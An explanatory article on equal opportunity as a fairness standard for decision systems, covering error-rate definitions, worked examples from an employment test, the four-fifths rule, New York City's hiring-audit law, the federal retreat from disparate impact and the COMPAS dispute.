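# Equal opportunity as a regulatory fairness standard: setting and enforcing a maximum gap in error rates between groups

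## What an equal opportunity rule measures

Equal opportunity, in statistics and machine learning, is a fairness criterion for systems that sort people, such as hiring tests, credit scores and passport gates. A system meets it when people who merit a positive decision (the job, the loan, the open gate) receive it at the same rate whatever their race, sex or age. A researcher in educational testing proposed the criterion in 1973, and computer scientists gave it its current form in 2016.

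Two groups' error rates are almost never exactly equal in real data, so an enforceable rule has to set a tolerance, which is the largest gap it permits. Several fields have rules with a tolerance, though some apply to something other than an error rate, such as the share of each group that an employer hires or the amount by which an instrument misreads.

### One table, two groups

All the rates in question come from a single table that compares decisions with the truth. A real example, small enough to check by hand, comes from a study of the General Aptitude Test Battery, a US Department of Labor employment test. The study covered 91 White and 45 Black carpenters, and Gottfredson's *The Science and Politics of Race-Norming* gives the counts. Passing the test is the positive decision, and a good worker is someone who merits it. The cutoff is the score a carpenter must beat to pass.

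| | White carpenters | Black carpenters |
|---|---|---|
| Good worker, passed (true positive) | 60 | 8 |
| Good worker, failed (false negative) | 11 | 8 |
| Poor worker, passed (false positive) | 9 | 5 |
| Poor worker, failed (true negative) | 11 | 24 |

Everything else is division.

| Rate | Calculation | White | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | good workers ÷ everyone | 71/91 = 0.78 | 16/45 = 0.36 |
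| Selection rate | passes ÷ everyone | 69/91 = 0.76 | 13/45 = 0.29 |
| True positive rate | good workers who passed ÷ good workers | 60/71 = 0.85 | 8/16 = 0.50 |
| False negative rate | good workers who failed ÷ good workers | 11/71 = 0.15 | 8/16 = 0.50 |
| False positive rate | poor workers who passed ÷ poor workers | 9/20 = 0.45 | 5/29 = 0.17 |
| Share of passes that were right | good workers who passed ÷ passes | 60/69 = 0.87 | 8/13 = 0.62 |

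Each of the common fairness criteria takes one or two of these rows and requires the groups to match. Selection-rate parity, also called demographic parity, compares selection rates and ignores who was any good at the job. A common way to express that comparison is the impact ratio, a group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group, which here is 0.29 over 0.76, or 0.38. Equal opportunity compares true positive rates: half of the good Black carpenters failed the test, against 15% of the good White ones. Equalized odds requires equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates as well, and the test misses on both counts, since it let through nearly half of the poor White carpenters and about a sixth of the poor Black ones. Predictive parity compares the last row, and there the gap points the other way. A Black carpenter who passed was less likely to be a good worker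 than a White carpenter who passed. So the same 136 people supply evidence that the test was too hard on Black carpenters and evidence that it was too easy on them. (With base rates this far apart, an imperfect test cannot in general satisfy all of the criteria together.)

Biometrics uses the same table with different names. A biometric system compares two images or fingerprints and decides whether they belong to the same person. Its false negative rate is called the false non-match rate, which is how often it fails to match two samples from the same person. Its false positive rate is called the false match rate, which is how often it matches samples from two different people.

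The Black true positive rate of 0.50 is based on only 16 people, so one more pass would have raised it by about six percentage points. With a sample that small, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.25 to about 0.75, which are the 95% confidence bounds. *A Comparison of Three Models for Determining Test Fairness* (Lewis, 1979), from the US Federal Aviation Administration, showed how large a difference chance alone can produce. Lewis simulated samples of 1,000 candidates from one population and labeled 100 in each sample at random as the minority, so the test was fair to both groups by construction. Even so, the large group's true positive rate ranged from 0.86 to 1.20 times the small group's.

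### The 2016 definitions

The formal statement that most later work uses is that of Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*. Let A stand for the group, Y for the true outcome (1 for someone who merits a positive decision, 0 for someone who does not) and Ŷ for the decision. Equalized odds means that Ŷ and A are independent once Y is known. For two groups and a yes-or-no decision, that comes to:

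Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = y) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = y), for both y = 1 and y = 0

Setting y to 1 gives the true positive rates of the two groups, and setting it to 0 gives the false positive rates. Equal opportunity keeps the first condition and drops the second:

Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = 1) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = 1)

Equal opportunity keeps only the half of equalized odds that applies to people with Y = 1, which Hardt and colleagues think of as the "advantaged" outcome, such as repaying a loan or earning a promotion. People who would repay should have an equal chance of getting the loan, and the definition leaves open what happens to people who would default. Hardt and colleagues chose this weaker condition partly because it lets the decision maker sacrifice less accuracy than equalized odds does.

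Their main objection was to selection-rate parity. A lender can satisfy it by choosing careful borrowers from one group and almost anyone from the other, as long as it approves the same percentage of each. When default rates differ between groups, selection-rate parity also rules out a perfect predictor, which would identify exactly the people who will repay. Equal opportunity always allows a perfect predictor, because the predictor's true positive rate is 1 in every group.

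Another argument for equal opportunity is that it gives lenders an incentive to improve their predictions. If a credit score predicts badly for a small group, a lender who cares only about profit has little reason to work out which members are good risks, and may refuse most of the group. Under equal opportunity, the lender has to keep accepting members until it has approved enough of those who would repay, which means also accepting some who will default. The lender can reduce the resulting losses by paying for better data. Without the rule, the harm from bad predictions falls on applicants, who can't pay for that data themselves.

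"Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning" compares fairness constraints using 301,536 US credit scores from 2003, with borrowers in four racial groups. It assumes a lender who makes money on anyone with less than an 18% chance of default, and calculates how much of the maximum profit the lender would keep under each constraint. A single cutoff for everyone kept 99.3%. Equal opportunity, with a separate cutoff for each group, kept 92.8%, equalized odds 80.2% and selection-rate parity 69.8%. Equalized odds reduces profit much more than equal opportunity because the lender must classify every group as poorly as the one that is hardest to classify, which in practice means deciding some cases at random. These percentages apply to one hypothetical lender and depend on counting a default on any account, a definition chosen because it makes the contrast between equal opportunity and equalized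 odds easier to see.

Hardt and colleagues used two hypothetical scenarios to show that passing or failing their criterion doesn't prove a score fair or unfair. In the first, the best available score draws on something like the languages spoken at home, which reveals a person's race but has no further bearing on repayment. In the second, the score is wealth, which determines repayment and happens to differ by race. Most people would judge the two scores differently, yet group, outcome and score can have exactly the same joint distribution in both scenarios. When they do, no test based only on those three variables can distinguish the scenarios. Hardt and colleagues therefore saw the criterion as a way to find problems that deserve a closer look, and a regulator who imposes a penalty based on the number alone goes further than they did.

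The paper also sets sampling error aside, on the ground that eight numbers describe the whole situation (the carpenters' table also has eight) and that anyone with reasonably balanced groups can estimate them very accurately.

### The same idea in 1973

The criterion was by then more than forty years old. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 had put American admissions and hiring tests under suspicion, and psychologists spent the next decade trying to define an unfair one. Cole, in *Bias in Selection*, compared five existing definitions and added a sixth, the "equal opportunity model". In Cole's notation X is the test score, X₁ and X₂ are the cutoffs for the two groups, and Yₚ is the lowest performance in the job or at college that counts as success:

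Pr₁(X > X₁ | Y > Yₚ) = Pr₂(X > X₂ | Y > Yₚ)

That is the 2016 definition in different notation. In *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness*, Hutchinson and Mitchell (2018) call the two definitions identical. They also trace predictive parity to a 1973 article by Robert Linn and equalized odds to a 1976 article by Nancy Petersen and Melvin Novick.

Cole criticized the ordinary practice of ranking applicants by predicted performance. When a test predicts poorly in one group, the predictions for its members bunch around the group's average, and few of them reach the top of the list. Capable people then lose places because the institution has a bad test. Cole wanted the institution to bear the consequences by selecting more people from the badly predicted group until it found a better predictor. Hardt and colleagues' incentive argument is much the same.

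Cole illustrated the effect with invented populations that have idealized bell-curve distributions and are modelled on patterns reported in studies of real admissions. In one case, 100 minority and 400 majority applicants compete for 100 places, and 31% of the minority and 50% of the majority would succeed if admitted. A given test score predicts the same performance in both groups, but the minority's scores are lower on average. Ranking by predicted performance admits 4.5% of the minority and 23.9% of the majority. Cole's model admits 16.4% and about 21%, which gives applicants who would succeed a 0.32 chance of a place, whichever group they belong to. In a harsher case, where the test also predicts less well for the minority, ranking admits no minority applicants, although 15.9% would have succeeded. Cole's model admits 17% of them. The expected success rate among everyone admitted is then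 0.75, compared with 0.81 under a model that equalizes the employer's risk, a loss Cole considered small.

In March 1976 the *Journal of Educational Measurement* devoted a whole issue to the debate, and Hutchinson and Mitchell report that work on quantitative definitions seems to have stopped after that. There were too many definitions, they conflicted, and no statistical result could establish which was best. Several participants, including Linn, had come to think that each formula involved a value judgement that its users should state openly. Petersen and Novick wanted institutions to drop parity between groups and maximise expected benefit, with a value placed on reducing disadvantage. Lewis compared three of the models for air traffic control training, found no statistical reason to prefer any of them, and called the choice subjective. Looking back in 2001, Cole described the results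 of the research as "ultimately disappointing".

Cole's criterion later appeared once in public policy. In 1981 the US Employment Service began converting scores on the aptitude battery into percentiles within each racial group, a practice known as race-norming. The National Research Council's *Fairness in Employment Testing* (1989) reviewed the policy, and its committee defended some adjustment of this kind. By Gottfredson's account, the committee wanted able minority workers to have about the same chance of referral to an employer as able majority workers, which is what equal opportunity requires.

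Gottfredson was a hostile critic of the criterion but raised useful objections. The criterion treats a barely adequate worker and a superb one as equally "good", and whether a test meets it can depend on the level of performance that counts as good. Any test that is imperfect but unbiased in the ordinary sense (it neither overpredicts nor underpredicts a group's performance) will fail it whenever the groups' average scores differ. Gottfredson also added points to the Black carpenters' scores until the two groups' true positive rates roughly matched. With the added points, 14 of the 16 good Black carpenters pass, a rate of 0.88 against 0.85 for good White carpenters. But 17 of the 29 poor performers among the Black carpenters also pass, so their false positive rate rises from 0.17 to 0.59, above the White rate of 0.45. The share of passing Black carpenters who are good falls from 0.62 to 0.45.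 The figures for poor performers come from a simulation on a very small sample, so the exact sizes of these changes mean little, but their direction is what one would expect. A rule about true positive rates alone would not detect them.

The Civil Rights Act of 1991 banned adjusting employment test scores by race. This ruled out one remedy for a gap in true positive rates, but people could still measure the gap and argue about how large it should be.

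### Difference, ratio, group minimum

A limit on that gap can take several forms, and they give different results. Suppose a passport gate recognises 99% of genuine travellers in one group and 97% in another, while a hiring test passes 60% of capable applicants in one group and 52% in another.

| | Passport gate | Hiring test |
|---|---|---|
| True positive rates | 0.99 and 0.97 | 0.60 and 0.52 |
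| Difference | 2 points | 8 points |
| Lower true positive rate ÷ higher | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| False negative rates | 0.01 and 0.03 | 0.40 and 0.48 |
| Higher false negative rate ÷ lower | 3 | 1.2 |
| Worse-off group's true positive rate | 0.97 | 0.52 |

If the gap is measured as a difference, the hiring test looks four times worse than the gate. For every 1,000 deserving people in each group, the test turns away 80 more from the second group than from the first, while the gate turns away 20 more. If the gap is measured as a ratio of false negative rates, the gate looks far worse, because a genuine traveller from the second group is three times as likely to be sent for a manual check. A maximum difference of 5 percentage points would therefore pass the gate and fail the test, while a maximum ratio of 1.5 would pass the test and fail the gate. A rule that uses a ratio must also specify which rates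 to compare, because the ratio of true positive rates makes the gate look nearly perfect. The gate's false negative rates are 1% and 3%, so its true positive rates are 99% and 97%, which are almost equal.

A group minimum instead sets a rate that every group must reach and does not directly limit the gap between groups. With a minimum of 0.95, the gate passes and the hiring test fails. With a minimum of 0.50, both pass. A high minimum does limit the gap indirectly, because no rate can exceed 1. If every group must reach 0.95, no two groups can be more than 5 points apart, while a minimum of 0.50 allows a gap of up to 50 points.

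A limit on the gap does not ensure that a system works well. A system that rejects everyone has a true positive rate of zero in every group, so it satisfies equal opportunity exactly. The employer in the example could also close the gap by making the test harder for the first group until that group's true positive rate fell to 0.52 too.

Test publishers have faced this choice for decades. After the 1970s, much of the profession's effort went into checking individual questions with a method called differential item functioning, which compares how often people of the same overall ability but from different groups answer a question correctly. The method limits a gap in correct answers rather than in decision errors, but the same arithmetic applies to error rates. Penfield, in *Fairness in Test Scoring*, describes two ways to measure the gap. The first is the difference between the groups' rates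 of correct answers. A difference under 0.05 is negligible, one from 0.05 to 0.10 calls for inspection, and a larger one needs careful examination. The second is the ratio of the two groups' odds of a correct answer, where the odds are correct answers divided by wrong ones. The Educational Testing Service, a large American test publisher, flags a question for removal when this ratio is about 1.9 or more and a significance test also shows that the gap exceeds a smaller set amount. The test reduces the risk of flagging a question because of chance variation in a small sample.

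The two measures disagree again when the two invented pairs are treated as right-answer rates. The gate's gap of 0.02 is negligible as a difference, but its odds ratio of about 3.1 is large enough for removal, given a big enough sample. The hiring test's gap of 0.08 warrants inspection as a difference, but its odds ratio of about 1.4 falls in the publisher's mildest category.

### What a rule has to fix

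Official documents now routinely list equal opportunity. *Bias in AI systems and AI aided decision making* (2021), a technical report from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, has separate clauses on equal opportunity, equalized odds and selection-rate parity, and covers acceptance criteria under another heading. Brookings' *Fairness in machine learning* notes that the research literature has not agreed on any single standard. A regulator that has chosen equal opportunity still has to write most of the rule, which means answering eight questions. The example of the carpenters shows how much each answer matters.

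1. The outcome that counts as truth. Someone decided which carpenters were "good". Raise that bar and the base rates, the error rates and the gap may all move. If the judgement of their work was itself biased, the true positive rate inherits the bias.

2. The error. By true positive rates the test was harder on Black carpenters. By the share of passes that were right, it was too generous to them.

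3. The groups. The study had two. Splitting them again by sex or age might expose a gap that the totals hide, and would leave even fewer than 16 people in some cells.

4. The comparator. The Black true positive rate is about 35 points below the White rate but only 28 points below the rate for all good carpenters together, which is 68 out of 87. A rule might compare each group with the best-served group, the largest group or the average.

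5. The tolerance, which includes its form as well as its size: a difference, a ratio (and of which rate), or a group minimum in place of a gap.

6. The statistical test. A rule can apply the tolerance to the measured gap as it stands, or to a confidence bound. In the second case it must also say who gets the benefit of the doubt. A regulator might require proof that the gap is too large before acting, or require the operator to prove that it is small enough.

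7. The tester. The maker, the buyer, an independent laboratory or the regulator could each run the test, and they have different access to the data. The carpenters' study could count good workers who failed only because their performance was on record whatever their score. An employer who hires only people who pass will never see that cell of the table.

8. The consequence. Standards are often voluntary, as Brookings points out, while a regulation can bring fines. Between those lie milder measures, such as a duty to publish the gap, to explain it or to repair the system by a set date, and harsher ones, such as taking it out of use.

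## The four-fifths rule in hiring

The four-fifths rule is the best-known tolerance in American regulation, and it applies to selection rates, not error rates. It comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies adopted in 1978 because they had been giving employers conflicting guidance about tests. A group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by that of the most selected group, and the agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of "adverse impact" on the less selected group. An employer who selects 90% of White applicants and 67% of Black applicants has an impact ratio of 0.74, which is below the threshold.

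### Why the rule does not define discrimination

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate by race, color, religion, sex or national origin. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the Supreme Court held that an employer can break this law without intending to discriminate. Duke Power had required workers to have a high school diploma or pass a general intelligence test. Both requirements disproportionately excluded Black workers, and neither had much to do with performing the job. Lawyers call this form of discrimination disparate impact.

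A disparate-impact claim has three steps, which Congress wrote into the statute in 1991. First, the worker must show that a particular practice causes a disparate impact. The employer can then defend the practice as job related and consistent with business necessity. If that defense succeeds, the worker can still win by identifying an equally effective alternative with less impact that the employer refuses to adopt. The four-fifths rule applies only to the first step, so a practice with a ratio of 0.5 can be lawful if the employer justifies it.

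The Guidelines do not require an employer to justify a procedure that has no adverse impact. If the procedure does have an adverse impact, they call for a validation study, which gathers evidence that the test predicts job performance or samples the work itself. These studies are technical and expensive, so employers have a strong incentive to keep the ratio above 0.8.

Raghavan and Kim stress in *Limitations of the "Four-Fifths Rule" and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness* that the ratio has never been a legal test. The agencies called it a "rule of thumb" for deciding where to direct their attention, and said that it did not settle individual complaints. Under the Guidelines, a smaller gap can count as adverse impact if it is both statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not count if it is based on few people. An employer's efforts to recruit or discourage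 a group can also change who applies, and therefore the ratio. In 1988 the Supreme Court remarked that the rule had given courts no more than a rule of thumb, and appeals courts have refused to treat it as decisive.

The lead agency's limited power also helps explain the rule's status. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) enforces Title VII, but according to its *Statement of Regulatory and Deregulatory Priorities* (2026), it can make binding rules under that law only about procedure, recordkeeping and reporting. Judges may be persuaded by its view of what counts as discrimination, but they are free to reject it.

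The 80% threshold came from California, whose Fair Employment Practice Commission put it in its guidelines in 1972. By the usual account, the commission's advisers preferred a test of statistical significance but doubted that field staff could run one. They settled on 80% as a compromise between members who wanted 70% and members who wanted 90%.

### Two employers, two tests

A ratio of hiring rates does not reflect the number of people involved. Suppose a small employer hires 80 of 200 men and 30 of 100 women, while a large one hires 4,000 of 10,000 men and 3,600 of 10,000 women.

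| | Small employer | Large employer |
|---|---|---|
| Men's selection rate | 40% | 40% |
| Women's selection rate | 30% | 36% |
| Impact ratio | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| Four-fifths rule | fails | passes |
| z | 1.7 | 5.8 |
| 95% confidence bounds for the ratio | 0.53 and 1.06 | 0.87 and 0.93 |

The z figure is the gap in selection rates divided by the typical size of a gap that chance alone would produce. The small employer hired 110 of 300 applicants, or 36.7%. If men and women really had the same chance, the typical chance gap would be

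√(0.367 × 0.633 × (1/200 + 1/100)) = 0.059

The gap of 0.10 is about 1.7 times the standard error of 0.059. The usual threshold for statistical significance is 1.96, which chance alone would reach only 5% of the time. The small employer therefore fails the four-fifths rule even though the difference is not statistically significant. Hiring two more women would have raised the ratio to exactly 0.8.

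For the large employer, the same calculation gives a typical chance gap of 0.0069 and a z of 5.8. A gap that large would occur by chance less than once in a hundred million times. The employer still passes the four-fifths rule, although it hired 400 fewer women than it would have at the men's rate, compared with a shortfall of 10 at the small employer.

The conflict arises partly because the usual significance test checks whether the ratio differs from 1, while the four-fifths rule checks whether it is below 0.8. Confidence bounds on the ratio can be used for both checks. The small employer's bounds include both 0.8 and 1, so its data cannot show whether it treats women equally or whether its gap exceeds the tolerance. The large employer's bounds lie entirely between 0.8 and 1, so it almost certainly has a real gap that is within the tolerance, though more data would not settle whether a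 regulator should allow that gap.

Raghavan and Kim point out that significance tests have a weakness too, because their results may reflect a firm's size as much as its conduct. A small firm can discriminate without producing enough data to prove it, while a very large one will show statistically significant differences that are too small to matter. Courts consider both the size of a gap and its statistical significance, but have no fixed formula for combining them.

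The rule is also stricter for selective employers. In another of Raghavan and Kim's examples, an employer hires 2% of White and 1.5% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.75, and fails with a gap of half a percentage point. A second employer hires 90% and 73%, a ratio of 0.81, and passes with a gap of 17 points. Comparing rejection rates instead would reverse both results, as with the passport gate. The first employer's rejection rates are almost equal, while the second employer rejects Black applicants 2.7 times as often as White ones.

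### Equal selection rates, unequal error rates

An employer can have a perfect impact ratio and still fall far short of equal opportunity. Suppose two groups each have 100 applicants, 50 of them qualified, and the employer hires 40 from each group.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified, hired | 38 | 25 |
| Qualified, rejected | 12 | 25 |
| Unqualified, hired | 2 | 15 |
| Unqualified, rejected | 48 | 35 |
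| Selection rate | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| True positive rate | 0.76 | 0.50 |
| False positive rate | 0.04 | 0.30 |

The impact ratio is 1, yet a qualified applicant from group A has a 76% chance of being hired and one from group B has a 50% chance, because the employer chooses well among applicants in group A and poorly in group B. Hardt and colleagues used a similar example, a careless lender, to argue against selection-rate parity.

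An employer can also meet equal opportunity but fail the four-fifths rule. Suppose that 60 of 100 applicants in one group and 40 of 100 in another are qualified, and the employer hires 80% of the qualified applicants and 10% of the unqualified applicants in each group. These equal rates satisfy equal opportunity and even equalized odds. But the employer hires 52 people from the first group and 38 from the second, and the ratio of the hiring rates is 0.73, below the four-fifths threshold of 0.8.

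Enforcement agencies could not simply have used true positive rates instead of selection rates, because calculating them requires performance records, which employers don't have for the applicants they reject. Selection rates can be calculated without those records. Raghavan and Kim observe that a company developing a hiring model does have records of performance or length of service for the past workers in its training data. It can therefore compare error rates before anyone uses the model, although the results will hold for real applicants only if the applicants resemble those workers.

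### The ban on separate cutoffs

The Civil Rights Act of 1991 bars an employer from narrowing a gap like the one between groups A and B by lowering group B's cutoff on a hiring test, if the groups differ by race, color, religion, sex or national origin. Under the act, employers may not adjust employment test scores, "use different cutoff scores" or otherwise alter test results on any of those grounds. Congress was reacting to race-norming, but the wording also covers an employer whose only aim is to equalize true positive rates. The separate cutoffs that Hardt and colleagues gave their hypothetical lender would be illegal in a hiring test.

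Employers may still look for a better test. According to Raghavan and Kim, developers of hiring software commonly do this by comparing selection rates across groups, removing the data that contribute most to any significant difference, rebuilding the model and repeating until it passes. Every applicant then faces the same model and cutoff. Computer scientists have also devised methods that use applicants' group membership to train a model but not to score anyone, though these are not yet widely used. Legal scholars disagree about how far a developer may take race into account at the design stage.

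### What a crude rule can do

Raghavan and Kim mainly object to developers turning an after-the-fact check into a design target. Some fairness software uses four-fifths as a default. A model that picks people at random satisfies any comparison of selection rates, so passing is not evidence that a model can identify good workers. Telling a computer to find the most accurate model with a selection-rate ratio of at least 0.8 also replaces the judgement of the psychologists who traditionally design tests and would want to know why one group was doing worse.

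A developer can also influence the result by choosing the test data. A model that passes the test on data from New York applicants may fail it on data from Atlanta applicants, or from New York applicants a few years later. A company could raise its ratio by adding well-qualified members of the disadvantaged group to the data, or make a statistically significant gap less likely by using a smaller sample. Neither change would affect how the model treats real applicants. A regulator cannot easily prevent this by keeping a standard dataset, because a model that scores video interviews needs different data from one that scores questionnaires.

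When software searches a website's profiles and recommends ten people to a recruiter, nobody has applied, so it isn't clear who counts as an applicant. The ratio depends on whether the comparison includes everyone on the site, people in the same industry or only people with suitable qualifications. Many employers also use scores to rank candidates and interview from the top down. A model can then pass the four-fifths rule at one cutoff while placing most of one group near the bottom of the list.

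Raghavan and Kim still see a use for comparing selection rates, mainly because the comparison does not depend on anyone's judgement of merit. If a firm's managers have underrated women for years, its records will show fewer "good" women than there were. A model trained on those records may have equal true positive rates for men and women by that biased measure and still pass over capable women. Comparing selection rates would reveal the shortfall, and the firm would have to explain it. The comparison also gives firms a reason to look for alternatives. Several models can be about equally accurate but differ a good deal in their impact, and a firm with no reason to search will probably not find the best of them.

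The 80% figure also has practical advantages. An investigator can check it with four counts, and an employer can check it before the investigator arrives. A false alarm does less harm when it leads to a request for justification than it would if it led to a fine. These advantages hold for a first screen but not for software that a developer has tuned to reach 0.8, because an investigator can then learn little from the ratio about where to look. Raghavan and Kim would have auditors also examine how accurately a model predicts for each group, while the outcome data are still available.

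### Impact ratios without a pass mark

New York City requires employers to publish impact ratios but sets no minimum. Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, covers software that substantially assists or replaces human judgement in hiring and promotion. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has audited it within the past year and a summary of the results is public. The audit must include impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two, such as Hispanic women. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.4 and comply with the local law, but Title VII would still apply, and a lawyer might use the figure in a discrimination claim.

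Many tools produce a score and leave the decision to the employer. For these, the city's rules compare the share of each group that scores above the median, whatever cutoff the employer uses. This can hide a large gap at the employer's actual cutoff. Suppose that equal numbers of men and women apply, that their scores follow bell curves of the same width, and that the women's average is a fifth of a standard deviation lower. About 54% of the men and 46% of the women score above the median, a ratio of 0.85. If the employer interviews only the top 5% of applicants, it interviews about 6% of the men and 4% of the women, and the ratio falls to about 0.66.

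Enforcement has been weak even though the law requires only audits and disclosure. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one instance of noncompliance, while the state's auditors found at least 17 potential instances at the same companies. The department relied mostly on complaints, which is a poor way to find violations because rejected applicants rarely know that software screened them out.

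### The federal rollback

Since 2025 the federal government has been trying to abandon the four-fifths rule and disparate impact, the legal theory behind it. In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which aims to end disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible" (quoted in Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability*, 2026). The EEOC then decided to stop investigations based on disparate impact. Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* reports that Kalpana Kotagal, the only commissioner appointed by a Democrat, denounced the commission's enforcement plan, pointing to the growing use of AI hiring tools that can be biased.

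In February 2026 the EEOC's chair, Andrea Lucas, asked the Justice Department whether the commission's interpretation of disparate impact was constitutional. On June 9 the department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, answered that it was not. Its opinion, *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), argued that employers who fear liability for unequal results will make decisions by race to avoid it. The main example was *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), in which New Haven threw out a promotion exam for firefighters after White candidates had outperformed the others. The Supreme Court held that this violated Title VII because the city lacked strong evidence that keeping the results would have made it liable.

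The Office of Legal Counsel therefore reads Title VII as reaching only practices that suggest a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination, and it sets three limits on claims:

- The employer's defense is easy to establish. Aptitude tests, background checks and SAT scores count as job related unless they are irrational or arbitrary.
- The worker must prove that the specific practice caused the disparity.
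- The worker must also identify an alternative with less impact that would serve the employer equally well, including in cost.

On this reading, an employer with an impact ratio below 0.8 would no longer have to produce a validation study. The office considers the Guidelines' requirements for these studies unlawful in any case, and counts 34 "essential" items of documentation for a study that relates test scores to job performance. Statistics could still be used as evidence of discriminatory intent.

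The office's worry about incentives is plausible. Raghavan and Kim also describe employers and software developers shaping their practices to avoid a statistical case against them, although they worry that the result may do nothing for fairness. The office goes much further when it classes even race-neutral changes as intentional discrimination if they are meant to alter the racial balance. That would cast doubt on the common practice of rebuilding a hiring model until its selection rates are close enough. The office is less convincing when it objects that virtually every employment practice has some adverse impact on some group. The four-fifths rule, which the office never discusses in its opinion, exists largely to spare employers from having to justify small differences.

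Crowell & Moring note that the opinion does not have the force of law, and courts may reject its reasoning. Federal agencies have nonetheless acted on it. OPM, the government's personnel office, removed the Guidelines from its hiring regulations through an interim rule, which took effect on July 31 according to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations*. Federal agencies must still use job-related selection procedures.

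The EEOC has meanwhile been dismantling related policies. In July it rescinded its 1979 guidelines on voluntary affirmative action without inviting public comment (DirectEmployers, 2026). That month it also proposed to stop requiring larger employers to report the race and sex of their workers (EEOC, 2026). According to Seyfarth, Kotagal objected that employers would still need such data to analyze disparate impact and validate their tests. In October the commission voted to rescind its 2012 guidance on screening applicants with criminal records (Colvin, 2026, *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*).

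The Guidelines appear to be still in force. The EEOC planned to issue a final rule in November 2026 rescinding the Guidelines' interpretive parts from January 2027, according to the National Law Review's *The EEOC’s Regulatory Agenda* (2026). Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the proposed rescission had gone to the White House for review. The commission seems not to have published a final rule by early December. A separate proposal would remove the duty to keep the records needed to compare selection rates by race and sex. That proposal has to go through public comment first.

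Rescission would leave Title VII as it is. Workers could still sue over disparate impact, states could still enforce their own laws, and the EEOC's abstract of the planned rule says other agencies may keep using the Guidelines. Employers would lose an official method of defending a test, and the National Law Review says it is unclear whether courts will keep relying on the old validation principles after rescission. It advises employers to keep their validation records, since a judge may still want to see them.

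## Reoffending scores and the conflict between fairness measures

Courts and prisons in the United States use risk scores to estimate how likely a person is to commit another crime. The scores help officials decide whom to hold before trial, how closely to supervise people on probation and who can leave prison early. In 2016 a dispute over one of these tools, COMPAS, drew wide public attention to error-rate comparisons. Its critics and its developer used different measures of fairness and reached opposite conclusions from much the same data. Researchers soon proved that such measures usually conflict.

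A positive result on a reoffending score is a label of higher risk, unlike on a hiring test, where it helps the applicant. The true positive rate is therefore the share of reoffenders whom the tool labels higher risk, and the false positive rate is the share of non-reoffenders who get the same label. If the benefit is release, people who will not reoffend merit it, so equal opportunity as Hardt and colleagues define it means equal false positive rates across groups for the risk label.

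### The dispute over COMPAS

COMPAS, developed by the company Northpointe, gives defendants a score from 1 to 10, using their answers to a questionnaire. Scores of 1 to 4 count as low risk, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high. For *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, ProPublica obtained the scores of people arrested in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014, and searched public records for new offenses within the next two years. It grouped medium and high scores as "higher risk".

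| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended, labeled higher risk | 1,369 | 505 |
| Reoffended, labeled low risk | 532 | 461 |
| Did not reoffend, labeled higher risk | 805 | 349 |
| Did not reoffend, labeled low risk | 990 | 1,139 |
| Base rate | 51% | 39% |
| True positive rate | 72% | 52% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| Share of higher-risk labels that were right | 63% | 59% |

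ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as their White counterparts to be labeled higher risk. Among defendants who did reoffend, COMPAS had labeled 48% of White defendants lower risk, compared with 28% of Black defendants. The disparity grew when only high scores counted as positive, and Black defendants were then three times as likely as White defendants to be falsely rated high risk.

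Northpointe replied that ProPublica had chosen the wrong measure. It argued that a fair tool should have equal precision across groups, a criterion called predictive parity. Precision, shown in the last row of the table, is the share of positive predictions that are right. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) confirmed that COMPAS met this criterion at any cutoff of 4 or more. Flores and colleagues defended the tool with a related criterion, calibration, which requires people with the same score to reoffend at the same rate whatever their race. COMPAS roughly met that as well.

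ProPublica's data contained an error, but correcting it does not settle the dispute. The journalists meant to include only people with two years of follow-up, but they also kept some reoffenders with less. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that a correction lowers the reoffending rate from 45.1% to 36.2%. It also lowers precision, because the extra reoffenders had made the higher-risk label look right more often than it was. The error rates barely change, because each is calculated only among people who reoffended or only among people who did not. The extra reoffenders therefore do not affect the share of non-reoffenders whom COMPAS mislabeled.

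### Chouldechova's identity

Chouldechova showed that the conflict was not peculiar to COMPAS. Take a group of 1,000 people in which half reoffend, and a tool with a true positive rate of 0.6 and a precision of 0.7. The tool correctly labels 300 of the 500 reoffenders. A precision of 0.7 means three wrong labels for every seven right ones, so the tool also labels about 129 of the 500 non-reoffenders, a false positive rate of 0.26. The same steps work for any group:

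false positive rate = base rate/(1 − base rate) × (1 − precision)/precision × true positive rate

This equation follows from the definitions of the four rates, so improving a tool cannot change it. If two groups have the same precision and the same true positive rate but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Reoffenders per 1,000 people | 500 | 300 |
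| Reoffenders labeled higher risk | 300 | 180 |
| Non-reoffenders labeled higher risk | 129 | 77 |
| True positive rate | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Precision | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| False positive rate | 0.26 | 0.11 |

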